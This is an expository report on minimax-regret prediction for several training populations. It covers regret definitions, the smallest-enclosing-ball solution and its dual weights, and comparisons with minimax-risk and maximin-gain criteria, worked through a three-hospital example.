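# Minimax-regret prediction across several training populations

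## Several populations, one predictor, and what regret measures

Minimax-regret prediction chooses one predictor for several populations. A predictor's regret in a population is how much worse it does there than the best predictor for that population. The method picks the predictor whose largest regret across the populations is as small as possible. It is meant for data in which the relationship between the measurements and the outcome differs between populations, but a single predictor must be used for all of them.

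The usual example is a group of hospitals that record the same facts about each patient on admission (age, blood pressure, a few laboratory values) and want to predict the length of stay. Similar patients may stay longer at one hospital than at another. One hospital runs its own rehabilitation ward and discharges early, while another has nowhere to send people, so patients with the same age and blood pressure stay longer. Sometimes the difference comes from how the facts are measured. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, point out that hospitals may follow different measurement protocols or buy their tests from different manufacturers, so the same recorded value may not describe the same condition.

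According to *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021), existing strategies for building clinical models generally don't allow for predictors that relate differently to the outcome in different settings, so even models built from large combined data sets need local revision. One widely tested model for coronary heart disease overestimates the risk, and *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that the size of the error varies substantially between settings.

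Fitting a separate model for each hospital is a good remedy when every hospital has plenty of data and every new patient comes from a hospital already in the data. It doesn't help someone who must publish one risk score for general use, or a hospital that has no data yet. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, developed their version of the method for records of this kind and applied it to kidney transplants from hundreds of centres.

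### Two ways for populations to differ

In this report, a population is one source of data with its own joint distribution of covariates $X$ (what is known beforehand) and response $Y$ (what one wants to predict). Papers also use the terms group, site, domain or environment. The joint distribution consists of the distribution of the covariates and the distribution of the response given the covariates, and either can differ between populations. The response function of population $k$ is the mean of the response given the covariates, $f_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_k[Y \mid X = x]$.

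*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes an ovarian cancer study that illustrates how much covariates alone can differ between populations. The study recruited patients with an ovarian tumour at 17 centres in 7 countries. Across the nine largest centres, the mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years and the median of the largest lesion diameter from 49 to 70 mm. These differences do not imply that a tumour of a given size in a woman of a given age is more dangerous in one centre than in another. The share of malignant tumours also differed, from 26% at specialised oncology centres to 10% elsewhere. Sicker patients, a different response function, or both could explain that gap.

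When populations differ only in the distribution of their covariates, one predictor can be best for all of them. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) describes this case, called covariate shift. If the allowed predictors include the common response function, that function is best for every population. If they are too simple to include it, the best predictor can differ between populations. Suppose the response function is $x^2$ at two hospitals, but only straight lines are allowed. The best line has slope 2 at a hospital whose covariate values lie symmetrically around 1, and slope 6 at one whose values lie symmetrically around 3.

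A change in the response function is harder to deal with. If patients with the same covariates stay four days on average in one hospital and nine in another, no single prediction is right for both, however flexible the model. To study this conflict by itself, theorists often assume shared covariates, meaning that $X$ has the same distribution in every population and only the response function and the noise differ. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for some of its guarantees and elsewhere lets the distribution of $X$ vary as well. Real hospitals will rarely satisfy the assumption exactly, as the ages above suggest.

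### Risk, baseline risk and regret

Anyone fitting a predictor chooses from some set of candidates, such as all linear functions of the covariates. This set is the model class, $\mathcal{F}$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in population $k$ is its expected loss there. With squared loss,

$$R_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

The baseline risk is the lowest risk that any member of the model class reaches in that population,

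$$R_k^* = \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_k(g),$$

and the regret, also called excess risk, is the difference:

$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = R_k(f) - R_k^*.$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when $f$ is as good in population $k$ as anything in the class. It depends on the class as well as the predictor, because adding more flexible candidates may lower the baseline and so raise the regret of an unchanged predictor. Mo and colleagues call the baseline the Bayes risk, but many authors use that name for the lowest risk of any function, whether or not it is in the class.

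The ordinary way to fit one predictor is to put all the data in one file and minimise the average loss. If population $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the data, then with enough data this leads to the pooled predictor, the member of $\mathcal{F}$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \pi_k R_k(f).$$

Mo and colleagues show that, for linear predictors and shared covariates, the pooled coefficients are the average of the populations' own best coefficients, weighted by each population's share. A hospital with 2% of the patients therefore gets a weight of 2%, and the pooled predictor can be far from the best one for that hospital.

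The pooled predictor minimizes average regret as well as average risk. The baselines $R_k^*$ are fixed numbers, so subtracting them lowers the average by the same constant for every $f$ and leaves the minimizer unchanged. However, minimizing the average does not limit the regret of any particular population.

### Splitting squared error into distance and noise

For squared loss, regret has a geometric meaning, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write the response in population $k$ as

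$$Y = f_k(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero at every value of $X$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. This variance is the noise level, the part of the response that the covariates cannot explain. The error of a predictor $f$ is then

$$Y - f(X) = \big(f_k(X) - f(X)\big) + \varepsilon.$$

Squaring gives the square of the bracket, the square of the noise, and twice their product. Once $X$ is given, the bracket is a fixed number and the noise averages to zero, so the product has expectation zero. What remains is

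$$R_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[(f_k(X) - f(X))^2\big] + \sigma_k^2.$$

The risk is a squared distance between the predictor and the response function, plus the noise level. No choice of $f$ affects the second term. If the model class contains $f_k$, one can bring the first term down to zero by choosing $f = f_k$, which makes the baseline risk exactly $\sigma_k^2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[(f_k(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

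Freni and colleagues draw the consequence: minimising the largest regret gives the same answer as minimising the largest squared error in a world without noise. Changing a hospital's noise level changes its risk and leaves its regret alone. (This is a result about the true distributions. With a finite sample one has to estimate the baseline, and noise matters again.)

The condition that the class contains every response function is a strong one. For linear predictors a version of the result survives without it. Let $\beta_k$ be the least-squares coefficients in population $k$ and $\Sigma_k = \mathbb{E}_k[XX^\top]$ the matrix of second moments of the covariates. Mo and colleagues write the risk of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$ as

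$$R_k(b) = (b - \beta_k)^\top \Sigma_k (b - \beta_k) + \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is now the mean squared error of the best linear prediction, so it includes the curvature that a straight line misses as well as the noise. The regret is the first term alone. A hospital where linear models fit badly does not have a high regret for that reason.

Regret therefore measures how much accuracy a population loses by sharing a predictor with others. It is a poor guide to how accurate the predictions are. In a hospital where outcomes are very noisy, a patient's forecast may be off by a week even though the regret is zero, because no predictor in the class would do better there on average.

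### The minimax-regret problem

With $K$ populations the method solves

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{1 \le k \le K} \; \Big\{ R_k(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_k(g) \Big\}.$$

The regret of a candidate $f$ in a population is its risk there minus the lowest risk the class can reach there. The minimax-regret predictor is the candidate in the class whose largest regret across the populations is smallest. To apply this to data, Mo and colleagues replace each risk with the average loss over the sample from that population. The shares $\pi_k$ do not appear, so a population with few records counts as much in the objective as one with many.

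Subtracting each population's baseline can change which predictor is chosen only when the maximum compares populations with different baselines. Within one population, the predictor with the lowest risk also has the lowest regret. Without the subtraction, the formula would give the minimax-risk predictor, which minimizes the largest raw error across populations.

### Where the criterion comes from

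From 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical problems as choices of action under uncertainty, and he proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book on the subject in 1951. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Savage measured the loss of an act as a shortfall: the most that any act could have earned in the true state of the world, less what the chosen act earns. He thought Wald meant this too, until Wald told him otherwise. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) defends the change with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit in any case, while using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who minimises the largest possible loss will throw the ladder away whatever the result of any test, which Savage thought absurd. If loss is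 measured as a shortfall, throwing away a sound ladder loses 2, so a test becomes worth having. The shortfall is now called "regret", a word Savage disliked because he found it "charged with emotion".

Savage's best argument for the minimax-regret rule concerned groups. Giocoli quotes him as arguing that when people with different beliefs must act together, the rule keeps small "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion". The prediction problem is similar, with hospitals in place of people. Savage also objected that the rule is undemocratic because it ignores how many people hold each opinion, and a similar objection applies to prediction. By the second edition of his book, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

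Economists were more hopeful about minimax regret. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, used it to study how a planner with data from a randomised experiment should assign treatments to people with different covariates. Savage and Manski both criticised the rival rule, which maximises welfare in the worst case, for keeping the status quo whatever the data show. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that the rule does this in problems where even unlimited data would not settle the effects of treatment. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a minimax-regret choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal". This work takes the maximum regret over possible states of the world, only one of which is true, whereas prediction across hospitals takes it over populations that all exist at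 once.

Learning theorists had long used regret to judge a predictor after training. In 2022, Agarwal and Zhang trained predictors to minimize their worst-case regret over a family of possible reweightings of data from a single population. Mo and colleagues extended this objective to several observed populations, and Freni and colleagues applied it to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

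### Three populations: A, B and C

A small example is enough to work through most of the theory by hand. Three hospitals record two covariates, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In every hospital both have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the covariates are shared. The response is linear,

$$Y = a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

and the model class consists of all linear predictors $b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2$. The hospitals differ as follows.

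| Population | Coefficients $(a_1, a_2)$ | Noise level | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 80% |
| B | (5, 0) | 1 | 10% |
| C | (2, 1) | 16 | 10% |

Because the covariates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the matrix $\Sigma_k$ is the identity and the regret is the ordinary squared distance between two points in the plane:

$$\text{Regret}_k(b) = (b_1 - a_1)^2 + (b_2 - a_2)^2.$$

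The class contains all three response functions, so the baseline risks are the noise levels, 1, 1 and 16.

Suppose the three hospitals adopt the predictor that is best for A, with coefficients (1, 0). In A, its risk is 1 and its regret is 0. In B, the squared distance is $(1-5)^2 = 16$, which makes the risk 17. In C, the squared distance is $(1-2)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2$, which makes the risk 18. The risk is therefore slightly higher in C than in B. But a predictor of its own would reduce C's risk only from 18 to 16, while B's would fall from 17 to 1.

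The minimax-regret predictor for the three hospitals is the point $(b_1, b_2)$ that makes the largest of these three numbers as small as possible:

$$(b_1-1)^2 + b_2^2, \qquad (b_1-5)^2 + b_2^2, \qquad (b_1-2)^2 + (b_2-1)^2.$$

Neither the noise levels nor the shares enter into it.

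## The minimax-regret predictor when covariates are shared

Each of the three expressions for A, B and C is the squared distance from the point $(b_1, b_2)$ to a fixed point in the plane. Minimizing the largest of them means finding the smallest circle that contains all three fixed points. Its centre is the minimax-regret predictor, and its squared radius is that predictor's largest regret.

The same geometry works for any number of covariates, and for response functions that are not linear, as long as the covariates are shared. Measure the size of a function $g$ of the covariates by

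$$\|g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[g(X)^2\big].$$

The distance $\|f - g\|$ between two predictors is then the root mean squared difference between their predictions over all patients. The same distance applies to every hospital because they all have the same kinds of patients. If the model class also contains the response functions, the regret of $f$ in population $k$ is $\|f - f_k\|^2$.

### The smallest enclosing ball

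In this notation the minimax-regret problem becomes

$$\min_{f,\,R} \; R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f - f_k\|^2 \le R \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The constraints hold exactly when a ball around $f$ with squared radius $R$ contains every response function, so the solution is the centre of the smallest such ball. Mo and colleagues prove this for linear predictors. When the covariates are correlated or have unequal variances, the ball is an ellipsoid in coefficient space.

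Two later papers extend the result to any convex model class that contains all the response functions. A class is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study prediction for a new population whose covariates are known but whose responses are not. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, apply the same geometry to medical and social experiments at several sites, where the function of interest is the average effect of a treatment on people with given covariates.

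There is only one centre. Suppose two predictors $f$ and $g$ both achieved the smallest possible value $R$. For their midpoint,

$$\Big\|\tfrac{f+g}{2} - f_k\Big\|^2 = \tfrac12\|f-f_k\|^2 + \tfrac12\|g-f_k\|^2 - \tfrac14\|f-g\|^2 \;\le\; R - \tfrac14\|f-g\|^2,$$

so the midpoint would do better in every population, which is impossible unless $f$ and $g$ are the same.

The centre also lies in the convex hull of the response functions, the set of all their weighted averages. From any point outside the hull, moving to the nearest point in the hull reduces the distance to every response function. The minimax-regret predictor therefore has the form $\sum_k \gamma_k f_k$, with non-negative weights $\gamma_k$ that sum to one. If the class of predictors already contains all these weighted averages, enlarging it cannot reduce the worst-case regret.

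### The example by hand

The coefficients of A, (1, 0), and of B, (5, 0), are 4 apart, so the smallest circle containing both has radius 2 and its centre halfway between them, at (3, 0). The squared distance from the centre to C, at (2, 1), is $1 + 1 = 2$. This is less than the squared radius, 4, so C is also inside the circle. The minimax-regret predictor is therefore (3, 0), with weights ½ on A, ½ on B and 0 on C.

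For the pooled predictor, one averages the three sets of coefficients using the training shares:

$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(5, 0) + 0.1\,(2, 1) = (1.5,\ 0.1).$$

| | Pooled predictor (1.5, 0.1) | Minimax-regret predictor (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in A | 0.26 | 4 |
| Regret in B | 12.26 | 4 |
| Regret in C | 1.06 | 2 |
| Average, weighted by training share | 1.54 | 3.8 |

Changing from pooling to minimax regret cuts B's regret by about two thirds but is worse for A and C, which together supply 90% of the data. The change helps the hospital that pooling served worst. It doesn't favor small hospitals in general, since C is as small as B and ends up worse off.

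The averages differ by 2.26, which is also the squared distance between the two predictors, $1.5^2 + 0.1^2$. This is no accident. For any weights $\gamma$, write $f_\gamma = \sum_k \gamma_k f_k$. Expanding the squares gives, for every predictor $f$,

$$\sum_k \gamma_k \|f - f_k\|^2 = \|f - f_\gamma\|^2 + \sum_k \gamma_k \|f_\gamma - f_k\|^2.$$

When the weights are the training shares, $f_\gamma$ is the pooled predictor and the last sum is 1.54, the lowest average regret any predictor can achieve. Any other predictor's average regret is higher by its squared distance from the pooled predictor.

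### Finding the weights in general

With a hundred hospitals and a dozen covariates, nobody can find the ball by drawing it. The identity above turns the search into a standard optimisation problem. The largest of several regrets is at least as big as any weighted average of them, so for any predictor $f$ and any weights $\gamma$,

$$\max_k \|f - f_k\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_k \|f - f_k\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_k \|f_\gamma - f_k\|^2.$$

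The last expression does not contain $f$. Call it $D(\gamma)$. It simplifies to

$$D(\gamma) = \sum_k \gamma_k \|f_k\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_k \gamma_k f_k\Big\|^2.$$

Every choice of weights thus gives a lower bound on the worst regret of every predictor. The dual problem is to choose the weights that maximise this bound. Because regret is convex in the predictor and the weighted average is linear in the weights, the minimax theorem applies, and the largest lower bound equals the smallest achievable worst regret. Both inequalities then hold with equality at the solution, and the second can do so only if $f = f_\gamma$. The minimax-regret predictor is therefore $\sum_k \gamma_k f_k$, with the weights $\gamma$ chosen to maximise $D(\gamma)$.

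The response functions enter $D$ only through a table of average products, $G_{kl} = \mathbb{E}[f_k(X) f_l(X)]$. In terms of this table, the dual is a quadratic programme in $K$ unknowns:

$$\max_{\gamma} \; \sum_k \gamma_k G_{kk} - \sum_{k,l} \gamma_k \gamma_l G_{kl}, \qquad \gamma_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \gamma_k = 1.$$

Its size depends on the number of populations, however complicated the response functions are. (In practice one has to estimate them first, which "Combining models fitted separately in each population" takes up.)

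For work by hand there is a more convenient form, which uses only the distances between pairs of populations:

$$D(\gamma) = \sum_{k<l} \gamma_k \gamma_l \|f_k - f_l\|^2.$$

In the example, the squared distances are 16 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 10 between B and C, so

$$D(\gamma) = 16\,\gamma_A\gamma_B + 2\,\gamma_A\gamma_C + 10\,\gamma_B\gamma_C.$$

Equal weights give a floor of 28/9, or about 3.1. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 on A, B and C give 4. Moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ to C, half from A and half from B, lowers the floor to $4 - 2\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2$, so C should have no weight.

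The pairwise form also shows that only differences between the populations affect the weights. Adding the same term to every response function, such as an extra day's stay for each additional decade of age, adds that term to the minimax-regret predictor and leaves its weights and regrets unchanged. Mo and colleagues call this property regression equivariance.

The dual also has a purely geometric version. If we draw a response function at random with probabilities $\gamma$, then $D(\gamma)$ is the variance of the draw, its average squared distance from its mean. Lim and McCann (2020), in *Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments*, prove that the largest variance of any distribution on a closed, bounded set equals the squared radius of the smallest ball enclosing the set. A distribution reaches this maximum only if all its weight is on the surface of the ball and its mean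 is at the centre. On a line segment, the maximum is a quarter of the squared length, reached by putting half the weight at each end, as with A and B.

The distance $d$ between the two response functions that are furthest apart gives a rough estimate of the smallest worst regret, without solving for the best predictor. The worst regret of any single predictor is at least $d^2/4$, because no point can be closer than $d/2$ to both functions. For $K$ populations, a theorem that Jung published in 1901, and that *Towards the methodology for solving the minimum enclosing ball and related problems* (2024) reviews, implies that the smallest worst regret is at most $d^2 (K-1)/(2K)$, which is always less than $d^2/2$. In the example, these limits are 4 and 5.33. The smallest worst regret equals the upper limit when all the populations are equally far apart, and then no pair of extremes can represent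 the rest.

### Why some populations drop out

At the solution, the worst regret $R^*$ equals the weighted average of the regrets, $\sum_k \gamma_k \|f - f_k\|^2$. None of the regrets in this average is larger than $R^*$, so the average can reach $R^*$ only if every population with positive weight has a regret of exactly $R^*$. These are the supporting populations. A population with a smaller regret must have weight zero. Zhang and colleagues express both statements in one condition,

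$$\gamma_k\big(\|f - f_k\|^2 - R^*\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

C's regret is 2, below the largest regret of 4, so the predictor would be the same without C's data.

Mo and colleagues show that a single population cannot determine the solution unless all the populations have the same coefficients. A lone supporting population would be the centre of the ball, so its regret would be zero. In a linear model with $p$ coefficients, at most $p + 1$ populations are needed to fix the centre. With five coefficients and a hundred hospitals, for example, at most six hospitals are needed.

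The weights need not be unique, even though the predictor is. If four hospitals lie at the corners of a square, one can put half the weight on each end of either diagonal and get the same centre. In such a case, we can infer little from a hospital's weight.

The method equalises regret only among the supporting populations. In the example, the only linear predictor with the same regret in all three hospitals is (3, −1), with a regret of 5 in each. It is worse than (3, 0) for all three hospitals, and much worse for C. Writing it as a combination of the three response functions would require giving C a weight of −1, which the dual does not allow.

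### What moves each predictor

The pooled predictor depends on the training shares. If A and B swapped shares, so that B supplied 80% of the records and A 10%, the pooled coefficients would move from (1.5, 0.1) to (4.3, 0.1). The minimax-regret predictor would stay at (3, 0), even if ninety more hospitals identical to A also joined the study. In a one-dimensional example from Zhang and colleagues, sites differ in a single coefficient, and the solution is halfway between the smallest and largest values, regardless of how many sites lie between them or where.

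Changes in the response functions have the opposite pattern. Suppose C's second coefficient rises from 1 to 1.7. The pooled predictor shifts slightly, but the minimax-regret predictor doesn't move, because C is still inside the circle. At (2, 2), C is outside, so the circle must grow to touch all three points. Its centre is then (3, 0.25), the worst regret is 4.06, and C gets a weight of one eighth. C's constraint also applied before, but it did not bind, so C had zero weight.

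A change in an extreme population has a much larger effect. If B's coefficients were (7, 0) instead of (5, 0), the first coefficient of the pooled predictor would move only from 1.5 to 1.7. That of the minimax-regret predictor would move from 3 to 4, and the regret in A would rise from 4 to 9. Hospital B, with a tenth of the data, would have more than doubled the regret in hospital A, which has most of it. This is an example of Savage's complaint about undemocratic rules, and it is a serious objection if B is unusual for a reason unrelated to future patients, such as a coding error.

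### The weights as a least favourable prior

$D(\gamma)$ is also the average regret that remains when one fits the pooled predictor to data from the populations in proportions $\gamma$. In the example, this regret is 1.54 with the actual shares, 3.1 with equal shares, and 4 with half the data from A and half from B. The dual problem is therefore to find the mix of populations for which the best single predictor has the highest average regret. The minimax-regret predictor is the pooled predictor for that mix.

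Statisticians call such a mix a least favourable prior. The name comes from treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses a predictor and an opponent, traditionally called Nature, chooses the population in which to judge it. Nature may choose at random, and the weights $\gamma$ are its best probabilities. A Bayes rule minimises average loss under a given prior, so here it is the predictor with the lowest average regret under $\gamma$.

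Recent work on choosing treatments from experimental data uses the same structure. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) shows that the minimax-regret rule it studies is the Bayes rule under every least favourable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which studies a related problem, uses the fact that every such prior puts all its probability on states of the world where the rule's regret is largest. The same argument gave hospital C a weight of zero.

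The game also provides a way to check a proposed answer. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) calls it "guess-and-verify". One guesses a prior, finds its Bayes rule, and compares the rule's average regret under the prior with its worst regret. If the two are equal, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. For A, B and C, the prior (½, ½, 0) gives the Bayes rule (3, 0), whose average and worst regret are both 4, so this guess is right. Guessing the training shares instead gives an average regret of 1.54 and a worst regret of 12.26, so that guess fails.

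A least favourable prior is a poor description of anyone's beliefs, despite the word "prior". A weight of ½ on B does not mean that half of all future patients will come from B. Someone who knows what proportion of future patients will come from each population can use those proportions as weights to get a lower average regret.

### One set of weights for every patient

The weights do not vary with the covariates. In the example, every patient's prediction is half of A's response function plus half of B's, which equals $3x_1$ whatever the value of $x_2$. The guarantee for these weights applies to averages over patients, and individual predictions can be much further off.

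In A, the squared gap between the prediction and the response function is $(3x_1 - x_1)^2 = 4x_1^2$. Its average is 4 because $X_1$ has variance 1, but for a patient with $x_1 = 2$ it is 16. In C, whose regret is only 2, the squared gap is also 16 for a patient with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, because the mean response is 2 and the prediction is 6.

For a patient with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the mean response is 0 in A and B and 2 in C. The minimax-regret predictor, $3x_1$, gives 0, whereas predicting 1 would minimize the worst-case regret for this patient alone. Doing the same for every patient means predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest response functions. If patients like this one occur, the midpoint predictor differs from $3x_1$, so its largest average regret must be more than 4, since only $3x_1$ achieves 4. Protecting a particular group, such as the very old, would mean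 treating them as a separate population, and then the covariates would no longer be shared.

When covariate distributions differ, fixed weights are generally not enough, as Freni and colleagues prove. It is easy to see what replaces them if the class contains all functions. Let $p_k(x)$ be the density of the covariates in population $k$. For given weights $\gamma$, the predictor with the lowest average regret is

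$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_k \gamma_k\, p_k(x)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_k \gamma_k\, p_k(x)},$$

so a hospital counts for more among the kinds of patients it sees often. For linear predictors, Mo and colleagues obtain a similar formula, with the matrices $\Sigma_k$ in place of the densities:

$$b = \Big(\sum_k \gamma_k \Sigma_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k \gamma_k \Sigma_k \beta_k.$$

Zhang et al. and Wang et al. keep the simple weights by measuring every distance over the covariates of one target population. The smallest ball is then the right one for that population's mix of patients.

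### When the class leaves out a response function

So far the model class has contained every response function $f_k$. When it does not, we can still handle linear predictors by replacing each $f_k$ with its projection, the closest linear function, and finding the smallest ball containing the projections. As before, the approximation error of the best linear function is part of the baseline risk, so it cancels in the regret.

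This convenience has a price. Suppose the true response function in C is

$$2X_1 + X_2 + 2(X_1^2 - 1),$$

and the covariates are independent and normally distributed. The curved term is uncorrelated with both covariates, so C's projection is still (2, 1) and the best linear solution is still (3, 0). C's baseline risk rises from 16 to 24, while its regret stays at 2. If one now allows a term in $X_1^2 - 1$, C's baseline falls back to 16, and the regret of the old predictor in C is suddenly 10. The new solution gives C a weight of one third, and the worst regret is 5, in all three hospitals. C was badly served before as well, but linear regret showed only 2 of the 10. The other 8 come from the curved term, which every linear predictor misses.

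Other convex classes need more care. Agarwal and Zhang prove that if $g_k$ is the best predictor in a convex class for population $k$, then

$$\|f - g_k\|^2 \le \text{Regret}_k(f)$$

for every $f$ in the class. To see why, expand the regret:

$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = \|f - g_k\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g_k(X))(g_k(X) - f_k(X))\big].$$

The last term is zero or positive. If it were negative, a small step from $g_k$ towards $f$ would stay in the convex class and reduce the risk, but $g_k$ already has the lowest risk in the class. In a linear class the term is zero, because one can also step in the opposite direction. In general, the squared distance is only a lower bound on the regret.

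A cap on the first coefficient shows the difference. Suppose $b_1$ may not exceed 4, perhaps because the hospitals want to limit the influence of any one measurement. The best allowed predictor for B is then (4, 0), which is 1 away from B's true coefficients. Projecting first and then finding the smallest circle around (1, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) gives the centre (2.5, 0). Its squared distance from (4, 0) is 2.25, but its regret in B is $2.5^2 - 1 = 5.25$. The true minimax-regret predictor is (2.875, 0), with a regret of about 3.5 in both A and B. Finding it requires the regrets, because the projections no longer contain enough information.

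Without convexity, the minimax-regret predictor may not even be a weighted fit. Agarwal and Zhang state that for any compact class, it has the lowest weighted loss for some choice of weights, but an example with two hospitals contradicts this. Suppose the only hospitals are A and B, and the only predictors available are A's own, B's own and (3, 2.5). A's predictor has regrets of 0 and 16, B's has 16 and 0, and (3, 2.5) has 10.25 at both, so (3, 2.5) is the minimax choice. But for any weights, either A's or B's predictor has a weighted average regret of 8 or less, so no weighted fit selects (3, 2.5). Neural networks of a fixed size and single decision trees of a fixed depth also form non-convex classes. Allowing averages of predictors, as Agarwal and Zhang suggest, restores convexity. In the example, averaging A's predictor with B's gives (3, 0) and lowers the worst regret from 10.25 to 4.

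## Comparing populations by regret, by raw error or by gain over a baseline

A worst-case method needs a scale for comparing populations, and regret is only one option. One can also compare raw errors, or compare how much a predictor gains in each population over a fixed baseline predictor, such as giving every patient the average length of stay. Each of these methods solves a problem of the form

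$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_k \; \big\{ R_k(f) - c_k \big\}.$$

All three criteria minimize the largest value of $R_k(f) - c_k$ across populations, where $R_k(f)$ is the risk of predictor $f$ in population $k$. They differ only in $c_k$, which is zero for minimax risk, the baseline risk $R_k^*$ for minimax regret, and the risk $R_k(f_0)$ of the baseline predictor $f_0$ for maximin gain, where minimizing the largest difference is equivalent to maximizing the smallest gain. Freni and colleagues can therefore fit all three with the same algorithm, changing one constant per population.

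In the example, let $f_0$ be the predictor that always outputs zero. Its risk in each hospital is the squared length of the hospital's coefficients plus the noise level, so it is 2 in A, 26 in B and 21 in C.

| | Raw error | Regret | Gain over zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error excused in A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 16 | 2, 26, 21 |
| Chosen predictor | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Regret in A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
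| Regret in B | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Regret in C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raw error favours C, whose noise it does not excuse. Gain favours A, because it excuses B and C so much more.

With shared covariates and a convex class that contains the response functions, choosing a predictor by raw error or by gain over a baseline instead of by regret can multiply the worst regret by at most four. Wang and colleagues prove that under these conditions all three criteria choose weighted averages of the response functions. If $d$ is the largest distance between two response functions, a weighted average is at most $d$ from each of them, so its worst regret is at most $d^2$. Every predictor has a worst regret of at least $d^2/4$. In the example, maximin gain multiplies the worst regret by exactly four.

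### Raw error and the noisiest population

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which researchers have used mostly for classification, aims to minimise the largest raw error. In the example it selects C's own coefficients, (2, 1), which give risks of 3 in A, 11 in B and 16 in C. Every other linear predictor has a risk above 16 in C and so counts as worse, however much it would help B. Compared with (3, 0), this choice lowers C's risk from 18 to 16 and raises B's from 5 to 11.

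Mo and colleagues give a condition for this kind of collapse. The minimax-risk predictor is population $k$'s own best predictor when

$$\sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \max_{l \neq k} \big\{ \|f_k - f_l\|^2 + \sigma_l^2 \big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the largest risk that $k$'s predictor has in any other population. For C it is the larger of 2 + 1 and 10 + 1, so C takes over once its noise level reaches 11. (The summary table in their paper has a minimum where their text has the maximum. The maximum is correct. With a minimum, a noise level of 3 would be enough, but at that level (2, 1) still has a risk of 11 in B, against 5 for (3, 0).)

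The takeover is gradual. If we vary C's noise level and leave everything else alone, the minimax-risk predictor moves as follows.

| Noise level in C | Minimax-risk predictor | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | (3, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | (2.9, 0.7) | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | (2.45, 0.85) | 2.8 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 11 or more | (2, 1) | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The relation between covariates and response stays the same from row to row. C's patients become harder to predict, and predictions for B get worse as a result.

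Wang and colleagues show how the noise gets into the weights. For minimax regret, the weights maximise the dual objective $D(\gamma)$. For minimax risk, they maximise $D(\gamma) + \sum_k \gamma_k \sigma_k^2$, so a noisy population earns a bonus. With only two populations, a squared distance $d^2$ apart, the weight on the first is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{2d^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. (The published formula lacks the 2 in the denominator.) Equal noise levels give equal weights, and then minimax risk and minimax regret agree.

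Agarwal and Zhang prove that the damage can occur even without covariates. In their Proposition 1, the response is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. There is one population for every $\mu$ between ½ and 1, and a predictor is a single number $f$ between 0 and 1. Its risk under squared loss is

$$R_\mu(f) = f^2 - 2\mu f + \mu = (f - \mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The last term is the noise level, which falls from ¼ at $\mu = ½$ to zero at $\mu = 1$. Setting $f = ½$ gives a risk of ¼ in every population. A larger $f$ raises the risk at $\mu = ½$ and a smaller one raises it at $\mu = 1$, so ½ is the minimax-risk predictor. The regret of $f$ is $(f-\mu)^2$, so the regret of ½ is ¼ in the population where the response is always 1. The minimax-regret predictor is ¾, the midpoint of the range of $\mu$, and its worst regret is 1/16.

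The minimax-risk predictor thus gives even odds to an event that always happens, because no other prediction does better on a fair coin. Agarwal and Zhang point out, however, that its regret is smaller than the minimax-regret predictor's when $\mu$ is below 5/8.

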